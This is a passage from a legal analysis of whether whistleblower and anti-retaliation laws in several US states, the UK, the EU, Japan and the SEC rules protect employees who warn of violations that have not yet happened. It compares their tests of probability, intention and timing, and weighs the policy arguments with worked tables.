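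An employee who told her supervisor that an order was illegal may be better off suing over that statement than over her refusal to follow the order. With the statement, she can be wrong about the law as long as her belief was objectively reasonable, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted in its account of another California decision. Nejadian's case went to the jury only as a refusal claim.

Section 20 of the Illinois statute used to have almost the same wording as California's, protecting a refusal to participate in "an activity that would result in a violation". The amended version, in force since 1 January 2025, requires only a good-faith belief that the activity would result in a violation. It does not expressly require the belief to be reasonable, although judges may be reluctant to protect a sincere belief with no basis. The worker in the Florida example, who loses there if the waste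 barrels hold only water, would have a good case in Illinois.

The federal position is less clear. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), its report on a companion bill, that the law should also protect an employee who "reasonably believes" an order would break a rule. But Congress put those words only in the Act's rule on disclosures, not in the refusal provision. By Bryson's method in *Rainey*, the omission suggests that the order must actually be unlawful, so an employee who refuses a lawful order by mistake takes a serious risk.

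Texas also seems to require real illegality, since Wallace wrote of "an illegal act" and said nothing about a suspected one.

The law should arguably protect refusals less readily than reports. A manager can carry on with the work while someone looks into a report, but a refusal may stop the work, and the order may have been legal. But an employee who obeys an illegal order may be committing a crime herself, and she often has to decide on the spot. A test of reasonable belief seems a fair compromise, because employers could still discipline people who refuse work for no good reason.

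### Objecting without refusing

Aaron Killgore's claim shows that the employee must also actually refuse. He objected to leaving the earlier helicopter flights out of the assessment, but his supervisor told him to "do what the client asked". The supervisor later told him to apologise to the Army's project leader for being disobedient, and he did.

He testified that SpecPro fired him before he got a chance to refuse, and that he worked on the assessment until his last day. The Ninth Circuit therefore rejected his refusal claim, although he had plainly received an instruction and called it illegal. His colleague Melissa Russ may have come closer to refusing, because she told him she wanted her name taken off the assessment if it did not deal with the earlier flights.

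Following *Nejadian*, the Ninth Circuit required an employee to identify the specific activity she refused to take part in and the specific law it would break. Federal employees must also have received an order, so Tuesday's announcement at the valve firm would not be enough for them. California's statute does not use the word "order", but an employee will struggle to show that she refused if nobody asked her to do anything. In practice, protection therefore starts close to the line between discussion and instruction in *Reid*.

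It also means that an employer can avoid a refusal claim by firing an objector quickly, a tactic the judges ruled out for reporting claims. The refusal ruling did Killgore little harm because his reporting claim survived, but an employee in a state that protects only refusals might have no claim left.

### The colleague who sees the plan

Refusal laws protect the person the employer asks to act. Hauck was in that position because pumping the bilges was his job. Claude D'Unger, an officer of a Texas charity that owned a ranch on the Rio Grande, was not asked to act.

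D'Unger suspected the ranch's foreman of harassing migrants, and the charity's chief executive told him "to drop it". In September 1997 the foreman handcuffed three Mexican teenagers and handed them to the Border Patrol. When D'Unger asked about them, agents said they had no record of the incident. He contacted two sheriffs, a congressman and the state attorney general's office, among others, and the chief executive fired him. Records later showed that the teenagers had reached the Border Patrol safely.

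A jury sided with D'Unger, but in *Ed Rachal Foundation v. D'Unger* (2006) the Texas Supreme Court held that *Sabine Pilot* does not protect someone whose employer merely asks him not to report a crime. Nobody had asked D'Unger to take part in "any impending criminal acts". Refusing to keep quiet would be protected only if silence was itself a crime, as it can be in Texas when someone suspects child abuse.

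An employee who is invited by his employer to break the law can still lose his case if he is fired for reporting it. Richard Winters said his supervisor at the *Houston Chronicle* had offered him a part in a kickback scheme with manufacturers of plastic bags. He reported this to senior managers, along with thefts and inflated circulation figures, and the newspaper fired him six months later. *Sabine Pilot* might have protected him if he had claimed that he was fired for refusing the kickbacks. But he claimed that he was fired for his report, so Justice Gonzalez (1990) ruled in *Winters v. Houston Chronicle Publishing Co* that the exception did not apply.

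Texas courts disagree even on whether the law protects an employee who checks if an order is illegal, as Hauck did when he called the Coast Guard. One appeals court has protected employees who ask the authorities about something their employer told them to do, but others have declined to. The Texas Supreme Court left the issue open in D'Unger's case because he had asked only about other people's conduct.

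In Illinois, refusals and reports come under different sections of the same Act. Section 20 covers refusals to take part in something that "would result in" a violation. Section 15 covers disclosures to public bodies about a practice that the employee believes in good faith "violates" the law or poses a substantial and specific danger, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*. FindLaw's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* gives the same wording for disclosures to supervisors.

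The valve engineer would therefore have clear protection in Illinois for refusing Wednesday's order. If the firm fired her for telling a director about the plan, it could argue, as in *Pace*, that nothing yet "violates" the law. She could reply that the word describes the kind of practice, as the Florida Supreme Court said of "is", or that defective valves are dangerous. A colleague who overheard the order would have to rely on those arguments, because he had nothing to refuse.

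## How do laws that expressly cover future violations set the threshold?

The whistleblower laws in Illinois and Michigan do not mention future violations, so employees there have to argue about the verbs and tenses in the statutes. Other legislatures and regulators have expressly covered future violations, but they use different tests for which ones count.

Minnesota's law covers a "planned" violation, so its test is intention. The UK's test is probability. Its *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers information that someone "is likely to fail to comply" with a legal obligation, and South Africa and Ireland later adopted nearly the same words. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires a higher probability, "very likely" in the official text on EUR-Lex. Japan's test is closeness in time. Its *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), in the official translation on Japanese Law Translation, refers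 to a fact that "is about to occur". In the United States, the SEC uses the same phrase in its whistleblower rule and in its rules of conduct for lawyers.

| Law | Operative words | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Statutes, section 181.932 | "a violation, suspected violation, or planned violation" | Intention |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, section 43B | "has failed, is failing or is likely to fail to comply" | Probability |
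| South Africa, Protected Disclosures Act 2000, section 1 | "has failed, is failing or is likely to fail to comply" | Probability |
| Ireland, Protected Disclosures Act 2014, section 5 | "has failed, is failing or is likely to fail to comply" | Probability |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 5(2) | "occurred or are very likely to occur" | High probability |
| Japan, Whistleblower Protection Act, Article 2 | "has occurred, or is about to occur" | Closeness in time |
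| SEC whistleblower rule 21F-2 | "has occurred, is ongoing, or is about to occur" | Closeness in time |
| SEC lawyer-conduct rules, 17 CFR 205.2(e) | "reasonably likely" that a violation "is about to occur" | Probability and closeness in time |

### Two days at Syltone

British judges have said the most about how probable a "likely" violation must be. Their starting point is *Kraus v Penna*. The consultancy Penna sent Paul Kraus, a human resources consultant, to help its client Syltone with a reorganisation and redundancies. He said he had told one of Syltone's directors that the proposed redundancies could breach employment law and expose the company to unfair dismissal claims.

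Kraus lost the work after two days, according to Personnel Today's *Tribunal ruling clarifies whistleblowing regulations* (2003). The solicitor Martin Edwards reported in *Public interest disclosures* that Syltone blamed Kraus's appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm for the project. An employment tribunal, which hears such claims first, struck out his case as having no reasonable prospect of success.

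The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed in November 2003, although lawyers usually cite the case by its 2004 law report. One of its two reasons was that "likely" means "more probable than not". At that early stage, Kraus had believed at most that there was "the possibility or the risk" of a breach, depending on what Syltone eventually did. The judges also rejected "may occur" as a paraphrase of the statute.

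The judges' other reason was that a reasonable belief protects a worker who is wrong about the facts, but not one who is wrong about whether the employer has a legal obligation at all. Kraus had not identified any specific obligation that Syltone was likely to breach.

The "more probable than not" standard is hard for advisers to meet because they are often unsure both whether the client will go ahead and whether going ahead would be illegal. If Kraus had thought each was 65% likely, the chance of a breach would have been only about 42% (0.65 × 0.65). Advisers also speak up early, when a breach is least certain, because the client can still change course.

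The likelihood of a breach should be judged by what would happen if nobody spoke up. An employee who expects her manager to listen may think a breach is unlikely because she is about to warn him, and it would be absurd for her to lose protection because she trusts him.

### What *Babula* changed

In March 2007 the Court of Appeal, a higher court, reconsidered *Kraus* in the case of Mr Babula, an American who had taken over a college business class in 2004. His students said their previous lecturer, Mr Jalil, had used the lessons to teach religion and had told Muslim students he wished for an attack like September 11 in London. Some students had already complained to the head of the school, who had done nothing.

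Babula thought that Jalil had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred and might do so again elsewhere, or commit an act of terrorism. He contacted the CIA and the FBI and told the college he had. He later resigned because of how the college responded, and claimed that it had in effect dismissed him.

The tribunal struck out Babula's claim because Jalil had divided the class by religion, not race, and inciting religious hatred was not yet an offence. Under *Kraus*, Babula's mistake about the law defeated the claim. The tribunal chairman added that he would otherwise have found the reports to the CIA and FBI protected.

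In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal sent the case back for a rehearing. It held that *Kraus* had misread section 43B, according to a summary by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions. A worker needs a reasonable belief that the information "tends to show" one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, and that belief can be wrong about the law as well as the facts. Lord Justice Wall wrote that the word "likely" does not imply that "the whistle-blower must be right", or that the facts must objectively show a likely offence.

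*Babula* overturned *Kraus* on mistakes of law but left the *Kraus* definition of "likely" in use. After *Babula*, the employee must show that she reasonably believed her information pointed to a probable breach, but she does not have to prove that a breach was more probable than not. If she believed only that a breach was possible, *Babula* does not help her, because it excuses a mistaken belief that a breach was probable, which she did not hold.

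### An architect on furlough

Ian Ritson's case shows that the *Kraus* definition is still in use. Ritson worked for a small London architecture firm. On 30 March 2020, early in the pandemic, its owner, Milan Babic, furloughed the staff under a scheme in which the government paid most of their wages while they did no work. Four days later, Babic asked Ritson by text for help with a project. Ritson replied that he was not allowed to work, and later wrote that "if we break the rules" and the tax authority found out, Babic might have to repay the grant. Babic answered, "It's your choice today but it will be mine later." The firm made Ritson redundant a week later.

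In *Ian Ritson v Milan Babic Architects Limited* (2024), Judge Tariq Sadiq of the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied *Kraus* and dismissed the appeal. Ritson had said in his witness statement that without his warning, Babic "might" ask other staff to break the law too. Sadiq thought this described a possibility rather than a probability. He did not object to Ritson's estimating what would have happened without the warning, and the puzzle about successful advice should be resolved by making that estimate.

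The judgment as a whole is consistent with *Babula*, though one sentence is misleading on its own. In it, Sadiq wrote that "it must be shown" that the failure to comply was more probable than not, which sounds like a demand for proof. But he had just set out the need for a genuine and reasonable belief, and he tested Ritson's claim against what Ritson said he had feared.

It is also not a strong precedent about probability, because Ritson would have lost anyway. The tribunal found that he was thinking only of himself and the firm, while UK law requires a belief that the disclosure is in the public interest. The tribunal also found that the real reason for his dismissal was redundancy. Ritson might have done better to argue that Babic was already breaking the furlough rules, but he did not include this in his grounds of appeal, and nobody had questioned Babic about it.

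A proposal that is still open for discussion is particularly weak evidence of a likely breach. In *Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010), a manager told his boss that a plan to cut redundancy pay was "disgusting", then sent the details to *The Times*. The plan would have lowered the maximum payment from 70 weeks' salary to 52, though the company eventually accepted a counter-proposal of 62. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that nobody could reasonably have thought the plan showed a likely breach, because the payments were discretionary and the company was only consulting staff.

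### Could "likely" mean less than 50%?

The *Kraus* definition of "likely" fits ordinary English, but British judges have given the word other meanings. In the disability case *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it meant "could well happen", a test that a 40% chance would meet.

The word "likely" sets a higher standard elsewhere in the Employment Rights Act. Section 129 lets a tribunal order interim relief, such as continued pay until the hearing, if a dismissed whistleblower is "likely" to win. The Employment Tribunal explained in *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited* that this means "a pretty good chance", which is significantly higher than more likely than not.

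The difference makes some sense. Ordering an employer to keep paying someone until a hearing is costly, so a tribunal should be fairly confident before doing it. Tolerating a warning burdens the employer much less, which is a reason to read "likely" in section 43B more like the House of Lords did in *Boyle*. The Court of Appeal would be free to do so. Until it does, it is safer for employees to assume that they must believe a violation is more than 50% likely.

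The words "tends to show" may help an employee who doubts that a breach will happen. Suppose she finds an email in which the finance director proposes to skip a filing. Taken alone, the email suggests that he will probably do it, but she knows that he often changes his mind and puts the chance at 40%. She could still argue that the information she disclosed tended to show a likely breach.

*Bolton School v Evans* (2006), which the judges considered in *Babula*, gives this argument some support. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that information can point towards a breach even if "other factors" show that none is likely. But the tribunal was discussing defences that the employee had not thought of, not doubts that she already had. *Kraus* also counts against her to the extent that the decision depended on what Kraus himself thought his information showed.

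### "Very likely" in EU law

Article 5(2) of the EU Directive covers information, including reasonable suspicions, about "actual or potential breaches" that have occurred or are "very likely to occur". The Directive defines breaches more widely than most whistleblower laws do, to include both unlawful acts and acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the EU rules it covers, such as a technically legal tax arrangement that frustrates the law's aim.

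Recital 43 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) states that effective prevention requires protecting people who reveal breaches that "have not yet materialised, but are very likely to take place". A recital explains a directive but does not create separate rights, and this one gives no percentage. If "likely" means more than 50%, "very likely" must mean noticeably more, perhaps 75% or 80%. A threshold that high would exclude many warnings that could prevent breaches, which is odd for a rule justified by prevention.

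The Directive sets a minimum standard, so member states may also protect employees who report less likely breaches. When Ireland amended its Act in 2022 to comply, it dropped the Directive's "very" and covered a breach that "is likely to occur". Germany's 2023 law kept the stricter wording. Several other countries left breaches that are "very likely to occur" out of their definitions, according to a report on the national laws available on EU Monitor.

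An employee in one of those countries may have little protection for an early warning. She generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer. A national judge must interpret local law to match the Directive as far as the local law's wording allows, but this may not protect her if that law refers only to breaches that have already happened.

### "About to occur" in Japan

Japan's phrase is stricter about time than the English translation suggests, because the original includes the adverb *masa ni*, which means something like "just" or "on the very point of". A filing due in six months would be hard to describe that way, even if the employee is certain that the company will skip it.

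The Act covers violations of about 500 listed laws that carry criminal penalties or administrative fines. The belief an employee needs depends on whom she tells, as Cabinet Office's *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026), an official summary of the Act, sets out:

- To report to her employer, she only has to think that there is wrongdoing.
- To report to a government agency, she needs reasonable grounds, such as having seen the wrongdoing or holding evidence of it. Alternatively, she can submit a written report with her name and other details.
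- To report to the press or another outside body, she needs reasonable grounds and a further justification, such as a risk of retaliation if she reports internally.

This sliding scale applies to the strength of the whistleblower's belief. The event must be "about to occur" even when she tells only her employer, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2025).

Japan's 2025 amendments to the Act took effect on 1 December 2026, the date announced in the Consumer Affairs Agency's notice to industry groups, *公益通報者保護法の改正について（協力依頼）* (2025). Someone who dismisses or disciplines a worker for whistleblowing now faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and a company faces a fine of up to ¥30 million. If an employer dismisses or disciplines a whistleblower within a year of the report, the law presumes the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. The amendments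 also extended protection to freelancers and banned employers from obstructing reports or trying to identify whistleblowers.

Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Whistleblower Protection Act (summary)*, the official English summary, lists four groups of changes, none of which concerns how close a violation must be for a warning to be protected. The stronger remedies make the existing timing test more important. An employee who warns in June about a December filing may be too early to benefit from any of these remedies. She may be protected if she repeats the warning in the last week of November, but by then her employer will have had five months to dismiss her.

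### The SEC's two rules

The SEC wrote rule 21F-2 in 2011 for its programme that pays and protects people who report securities violations. A whistleblower must give the SEC written information about a "possible violation" that has occurred, is ongoing or is about to occur. To sue for retaliation, she must also reasonably believe that the information relates to a possible violation.

"Possible" sets a low standard of certainty. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that the information should have a "facially plausible relationship" to a securities violation, which rules out frivolous reports but does not require better than even odds. "About to occur" limits how far ahead the violation can be. It is unclear how the two phrases combine when the doubt is about whether the violation will happen. If a company has a 40% chance of skipping a filing due tomorrow, a violation is possible,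 but some judges would hesitate to say that it is about to occur.

Protection under this rule also requires reporting to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the retaliation provision the rule implements does not cover someone who has complained only within the company. That person would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, under which the Labor Department's *Sylvester* rule protects warnings of a violation that is "likely to happen".

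The SEC's conduct rules for lawyers, in 17 CFR Part 205, impose a duty instead of giving protection. A lawyer who represents a company before the SEC must report evidence of a material violation, normally to the company's chief legal officer. The duty arises when the evidence would make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that it is "reasonably likely" that a violation has occurred, is ongoing or is about to occur.

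That definition combines probability with closeness in time, but the SEC set the required probability lower than British law does. It said in 2003 that "reasonably likely" means more than a mere possibility but need not mean "more likely than not". A lawyer cannot sue under the rules if the company fires her for complying, but she may tell the board of directors that she believes this is why she was fired.

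### What counts as a plan in Minnesota

Minnesota's courts have said little about how firm a plan must be to count as a "planned violation". The leading decision on the 2013 amendment, the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Friedlander v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2017), is about the employee's motive. Under earlier cases, an employee had to be speaking in order to expose an illegality, which was hard to show if the listeners already knew about it. The court held that the amendment removed this requirement.

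That helps employees who give early warnings, because the obvious person to warn about a plan is often the manager who made it. Under the old rule, an employer could have argued that an employee who warned that manager disclosed nothing, since the manager already knew about the plan.

In ordinary English, a person who plans something has decided on it or at least intends it. Christy Long's stated intention to buy a stove, which was not enough to protect Barbara Pace in Michigan, would probably count as a plan in Minnesota. So would the decision John Grundtner's superior made about the building in Crookston. A manager who only wonders aloud about leaving out test results has not planned to do so. A firm that will probably miss a deadline because it has too few accountants has not planned to miss it, even if everyone expects it to.

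The manager may also have planned an act without realising that it is illegal. An employer could argue that the manager planned the act but not a violation. This would be a poor reading of the statute, since an employee could then lose protection because her manager didn't know the law, and she may be the only person able to tell him that the act is illegal.

In *Kratzer v. Welsh Companies* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a report is protected only if the conduct would be illegal on the facts the employee alleges. If courts apply the same rule to plans, an employee could be wrong about what her manager intends and still be protected, but not if she is wrong about whether the plan would break the law. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar distinction in *Babula*.

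### Is a reasonable belief enough?

Babula could succeed even if Jalil had committed no offence, and the EU, South African and Irish laws also excuse reasonable mistakes. Article 6 of the Directive requires the person reporting to have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time and fell within the Directive's scope. The reference to scope suggests that a reasonable mistake about whether a breach was "very likely" should be excused too. An employer could still argue that a judge must decide that question independently, because "very likely" is part of the definition of information on breaches.

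A tribunal also should not follow the *Livingston* majority in judging an employee's forecast by hindsight, because a 70% forecast should turn out wrong three times in ten.

Recent British cases put even more weight on what the employee thought. In *Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited* (2026), a tribunal had concentrated on the employee's motive for making her disclosures. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal should have decided whether she genuinely believed the disclosures were in the public interest, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position (barrister Grace Nicholls, 2026, *EAT reviews "state of mind" element of s43B*).

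This focus disadvantages cautious employees. Under *Mason*, a US federal employee may call a violation "possible" and still be protected. In Britain, *Kraus* does not cover an employee who testifies that she thought her employer "might" break the law. A more easily alarmed colleague with the same evidence may honestly say that she thought the employer would break it. The colleague's belief must still be reasonable, but where the evidence could support either view, only hers can qualify for protection.

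### One missed filing under each test

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 40% chance that her company will skip a required filing in six months. Nobody has decided to skip it, but the finance team is understaffed. The table starts with that case and then varies the probability, the date and how firm the plan is. It assumes that her estimate is reasonable, that each law covers the filing and that she has told the right person, which under the SEC's rule includes the SEC. The laws of South Africa and Ireland should generally lead to the same results as the UK's, though their courts need not follow *Kraus*.

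| What the employee believes | UK | EU | Japan | Minnesota | SEC rule 21F-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance, in six months, no decision | No | No | No | No | No |
| 60% chance, in six months, no decision | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No |
| 90% chance, in six months, no decision | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| 40% chance, due tomorrow, no decision | No | No | Doubtful | No | Arguable |
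| 40% chance, in six months, finance director has decided to skip it | Probably not | No | No | Yes | No |
| 90% chance, due tomorrow, finance director has decided to skip it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A firm plan can easily have less than an even chance of success, as in the fifth row. The finance director may be determined to skip the filing while the employee expects the auditors to stop him. Minnesota protects her because protection there depends on his intention. In the UK, she could try arguing that his decision "tends to show" a likely breach, despite her confidence in the auditors.

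The third row is the reverse. A 90% chance is about as much certainty as anyone can expect six months ahead, and it satisfies both European tests. But no one intends the violation, which weakens her claim in Minnesota, and it is too far off to qualify in Japan or with the SEC. If the finance director then announced that he would hire no one and let the deadline pass, Minnesota would probably protect her as well, although the probability and the date had hardly changed.

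In the fourth row, a lawyer who represents the company before the SEC may be required to report a violation internally without being protected from retaliation for doing so. A 40% chance of a material violation tomorrow may be "reasonably likely", in which case Part 205 requires her to report it to the chief legal officer. If the company fires her for that report, Part 205 gives her no right to sue, and she has no claim under rule 21F-2 unless she has also written to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her only if she believed the violation was "likely to happen", and at 40% she probably did not.

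## What are the reasons for and against protecting early warnings?

A legislature that protects warnings of future violations has to decide how many mistaken warnings it will accept to get the sound ones. Rodrigues (2022), writing about financial fraud, argues that legislators and scholars have overlooked this question, and that the result is "stab-in-the-dark" whistleblower laws. The thresholds now in force seem to fit that description, since they range from a "possible" violation to a "very likely" one.

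### Prevention and punishment

The main argument for covering early warnings is that preventing a violation is usually better than punishing it. Lourie relied on this in *Reid*, and even opponents of broad protection accept part of it. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2006), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Wyeth against Mark Livingston and argued that Sarbanes-Oxley covers only violations that have occurred or that someone is attempting. But it also praised whistleblowers as an "early warning signal" that can alert managers to securities fraud in time to correct it. The Chamber could reply that managers can still correct a fraud that has begun, but by then some investors may have bought shares on false information.

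The Chamber's brief also notes that the Senate report on the Act expressed shock at how Enron treated Sherron Watkins, an employee who tried to report accounting irregularities. The company asked for advice on whether it could legally fire her. Congress plainly wanted companies to listen to people like Watkins, but the irregularities she reported already existed, so her story is weak evidence that senators were thinking about warnings of future violations.

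The best reply to the argument from prevention is that some violations are easy to put right. A bank that underpays a lender can send him the difference next month, whereas nobody can recover bilge water once a deckhand has pumped it into a river. Waiting does much less harm in the bank's case, but a law that covers every future violation treats the two alike.

### The employee who has to wait

The Merit Systems Protection Board pointed out in *Ward* that if protection starts only once a violation occurs, an employee who sees one coming must either speak without protection or keep quiet and risk sharing the blame. Judge Niemeyer answered in *Jordan*, the harassment case, that employees need not complain until there is something unlawful to complain about.

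An onlooker can wait until Friday's false report has been filed and then disclose it safely, although the public loses the chance to stop it. The valve engineer can't wait, because she must either alter the results or refuse. A refusal law may protect her, but in California she would have to be right that the order was unlawful.

Unclear rules can also silence people whom the law would protect. Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, argues that employees who do not know whether they are covered must judge for themselves whether a problem is serious enough, and that many will say nothing. The National Whistleblower Center's *Sylvester v. Parexel International* predicts that a stricter test for Sarbanes-Oxley claims would have meant fewer whistleblowers. Both predictions are plausible, but neither comes with a measurement of how many warnings a stricter test would suppress.

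Research on why people report wrongdoing gives some indirect support for protecting early warnings. *The Mouth of Truth* (Bishara, Callahan and Dworkin, 2013) cites studies finding that employees are more likely to report wrongdoing if they think the report will fix it. A plan is easier to change than a finished act, so employees may be most willing to report at the planning stage if it is safe to do so.

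### Warnings that work

If an employer heeds an early warning, the violation never happens. A law that protects only reports of actual violations therefore does not protect employees like John Grundtner, the Minnesota architect whose university dropped the unlawful plan he had objected to.

An employee who warns of a violation needs protection from retaliation whether or not she changed anyone's mind. Her employer can object that it might have dropped the plan anyway, and that a court that credits every abandoned plan to the person who objected will credit many people who changed nothing. This is true, but the protection only stops the employer from punishing her for speaking, and she doesn't have to have prevented a violation to need that.

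### Loose talk and rejected plans

Employers argue more convincingly that protecting early warnings could discourage internal debate. People suggest ideas they would never carry out. A finance director who fears that any half-formed suggestion may turn up in a lawsuit will discuss awkward options with fewer people, and may exclude someone who knows whether those options are legal.

The usual reply is that whistleblower laws do not punish discussion. If an employer hears an objection, drops the plan and leaves the objector alone, the objector has no retaliation claim. The same reply applies to the complaint that an employer that considered and rejected a bad plan did nothing wrong. That may be true, but the lawsuit is about the employer's decision to fire the person who objected.

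Protecting early warnings can expose firms to lawsuits over ordinary dismissals. An employee who objected in March and was fired for poor work in September can still sue. Under a federal law such as Sarbanes-Oxley, once she shows that the objection contributed to her dismissal, the firm bears the heavier burden of proof. An employee who expects to be fired might even raise a concern to gain that advantage. Bad ideas are much more common than violations, so a law that covered every bad idea would give her many more opportunities to do this. That is a good reason to leave objections unprotected when someone is only musing about an idea, though not when someone has stated an intention to act on it.

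### Forecasts that nobody can disprove

One reason against protecting early warnings is that they can be hard for an employer to disprove. If Livingston had said that Wyeth had already lied to the Food and Drug Administration, Wyeth could have produced its records, but it had no comparable way to prove that it would not lie in October.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described a longer chain of events than the judges later did. Wyeth would have to miss the deadline, its plan for catching up would have to be rejected, the regulator would have to impose sanctions, the sanctions would have to be large enough that shareholders ought to be told, and Wyeth would have to hide them. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance of following the one before, the chance of all five would be only about 17%. The Chamber also complained that new connections to shareholders had appeared in Livingston's account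 as his case moved from the Labor Department to the appeals court.

But a court can consider what the employee knew and said at the time, without deciding what the company would have done. The employer can use ordinary evidence to dispute an alleged order, draft or date. A dated email also records what the employee predicted, so later accounts can't make the prediction seem more accurate than it was. Private conversations are still hard to prove, as when Christy Long denied ever discussing the stove with Barbara Pace, but they are just as hard to prove when the wrongdoing has already happened.

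### What false alarms cost, and how common they are

The Chamber warned that employees like Watkins would have to "wait in line" behind people with weak claims. *Do Meritless Whistleblower Claims Hurt Companies and Shareholders?* (2023) describes a similar problem at the SEC, where meritless claims significantly delay work on valid tips.

Internal warnings do not add to those queues, but they burden employers more than Ali suggests. Ali argues that the burden is very small because an employer may choose not to investigate. But a company that ignores a warning which then comes true will look much worse than one that never received it, so a careful company will investigate. Investigations also burden the person accused. Long's employer investigated her over the stove and found no wrongdoing.

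Still, companies that receive many internal reports seem to do better. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argues that a high number of reports shows managers trying to get ahead of problems, not necessarily that the firm has more problems. The research behind their argument linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to U4's *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*. The link may not be causal, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

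NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) provides the largest set of figures on how often internal reports prove correct. NAVEX, which sells reporting software, analysed 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found that 44% of the allegations they had enough information to judge were wholly or partly correct. The rate was 50% when reporters gave their names and 34% when they did not.

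Australia's corporate regulator found a lower rate in a survey of 134 companies, which on average substantiated 24% of the disclosures that qualified for protection under Australian law (ASIC, 2025). The rate partly reflects how thoroughly a company investigates. Companies that finished their investigations within three weeks on average substantiated only 15%, compared with 26% to 33% for slower ones, although only four companies were that fast.

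Neither survey counts forecasts separately. NAVEX measures the time between an incident and its report, a median of eight days, so it assumes that an incident has already happened. If an early warning prevents a violation, investigators may well record it as unsubstantiated because they find that nothing happened. The closest category to a forecast is "imminent threat" to people, animals or property, where investigators substantiated 83% of reports. That suggests urgent warnings are often right, but it is weak evidence of whether a manager will carry out a plan to falsify accounts.

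### A worked comparison

Suppose that legal protection leads employees to give 100 early warnings they would otherwise have kept to themselves. A warning is sound if the violation would have happened without it. Assume that sound warnings, including those that managers ignore, save an average of $100,000 each, and that all other warnings are false alarms. The dollar figures are invented. The shares of 24% and 44% come from the two surveys and are only illustrations, since nobody knows the true share for forecasts.

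| Sound warnings out of 100 | Net result if a false alarm costs $5,000 | If it costs $25,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +$25,000 | −$1,875,000 | −$9,000,000 |
| 24 | +$2,020,000 | +$500,000 | −$5,200,000 |
| 44 | +$4,120,000 | +$3,000,000 | −$1,200,000 |
| 60 | +$5,800,000 | +$5,000,000 | +$2,000,000 |

In the second row, for example, 24 sound warnings save $2.4 million. The 76 false alarms cost $25,000 each, or $1.9 million in total, so the net gain is $500,000.

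Protection breaks even when the share of warnings that are sound equals C ÷ (B + C), where C is the cost of a false alarm and B is the saving from a sound warning. If a sound warning saves $100,000, that share is about 5% when a false alarm costs $5,000, 20% when it costs $25,000 and 50% when it costs $100,000. A single warning becomes worth having when the probability that it is sound reaches the same fraction.

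On this arithmetic, Britain's "more probable than not" test is right only if a false alarm costs as much as preventing a violation saves. If the EU's "very likely" means 80%, that test is right only if a false alarm costs four times what preventing a violation saves. For most serious violations, a false alarm seems to cost less than prevention saves. If a violation would do $10 million of damage and a false alarm costs $25,000, a warning is worth having even when the chance of a violation is 1 in 400.

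Legislatures should not write that number into a statute, because employees cannot tell a 1-in-400 chance from a 1-in-4,000 chance, and a threshold that low would cover nearly every bad idea anyone mentions. But the calculation favours a threshold below even odds, such as the "reasonably likely" standard in the SEC's rules for lawyers. The calculation leaves out fairness to the employee and any violations that managers never plan because they expect someone to object. It also adds up costs and savings that fall on different people. The company pays for most false alarms, while the public often benefits from the sound warnings, so companies will tend to want a higher threshold than the public should want.

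### Designs that answer the objections

Requiring the violation to be imminent should raise the share of sound warnings, because people are less likely to abandon a plan they are about to carry out, but it leaves less time to prevent the violation. The median case in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close, and companies in ASIC's data took 49 days on average. If the law protects a warning only in the last week, most investigations will finish after the violation. A director can stop a filing in an hour, but only by acting before anyone has investigated. Requiring the violation to be probable instead would filter out weak warnings without reducing the time available to prevent it.

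Requiring employees to report internally first makes false alarms less harmful, since fewer people hear about them. Bishara and colleagues would let employers with clear and effective procedures require this, with exceptions. They note that most employees go to their employer first anyway. New Jersey's statute, as they describe it, requires written notice to a supervisor and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem, except where the employee fears physical harm in an emergency. That exception is too narrow for many early warnings. The valve engineer's manager made the plan himself and gives the order only two days before the filing. Alaska's rule would suit her better. It lets public employers require a written internal report first, but excuses employees who reasonably expect no prompt response or who fear reprisal.

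Ali's proposal for health and safety reports would protect any reasonable concern that an employee raises with a supervisor. The employee would still have to prove that the report caused her dismissal, and the employer could still win by showing an overriding justification.

A law that protects only reports to a regulator may lose some of the benefit of early warnings. In an economic model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reports help companies prevent crime, while external reports help regulators deter it. As the reward for external reporting rises, internal reporting first increases and then falls to zero. The model concerns rewards, not protection from dismissal, but the SEC's programme offers either one only to people who report to the agency, not to those who warn only their employer.

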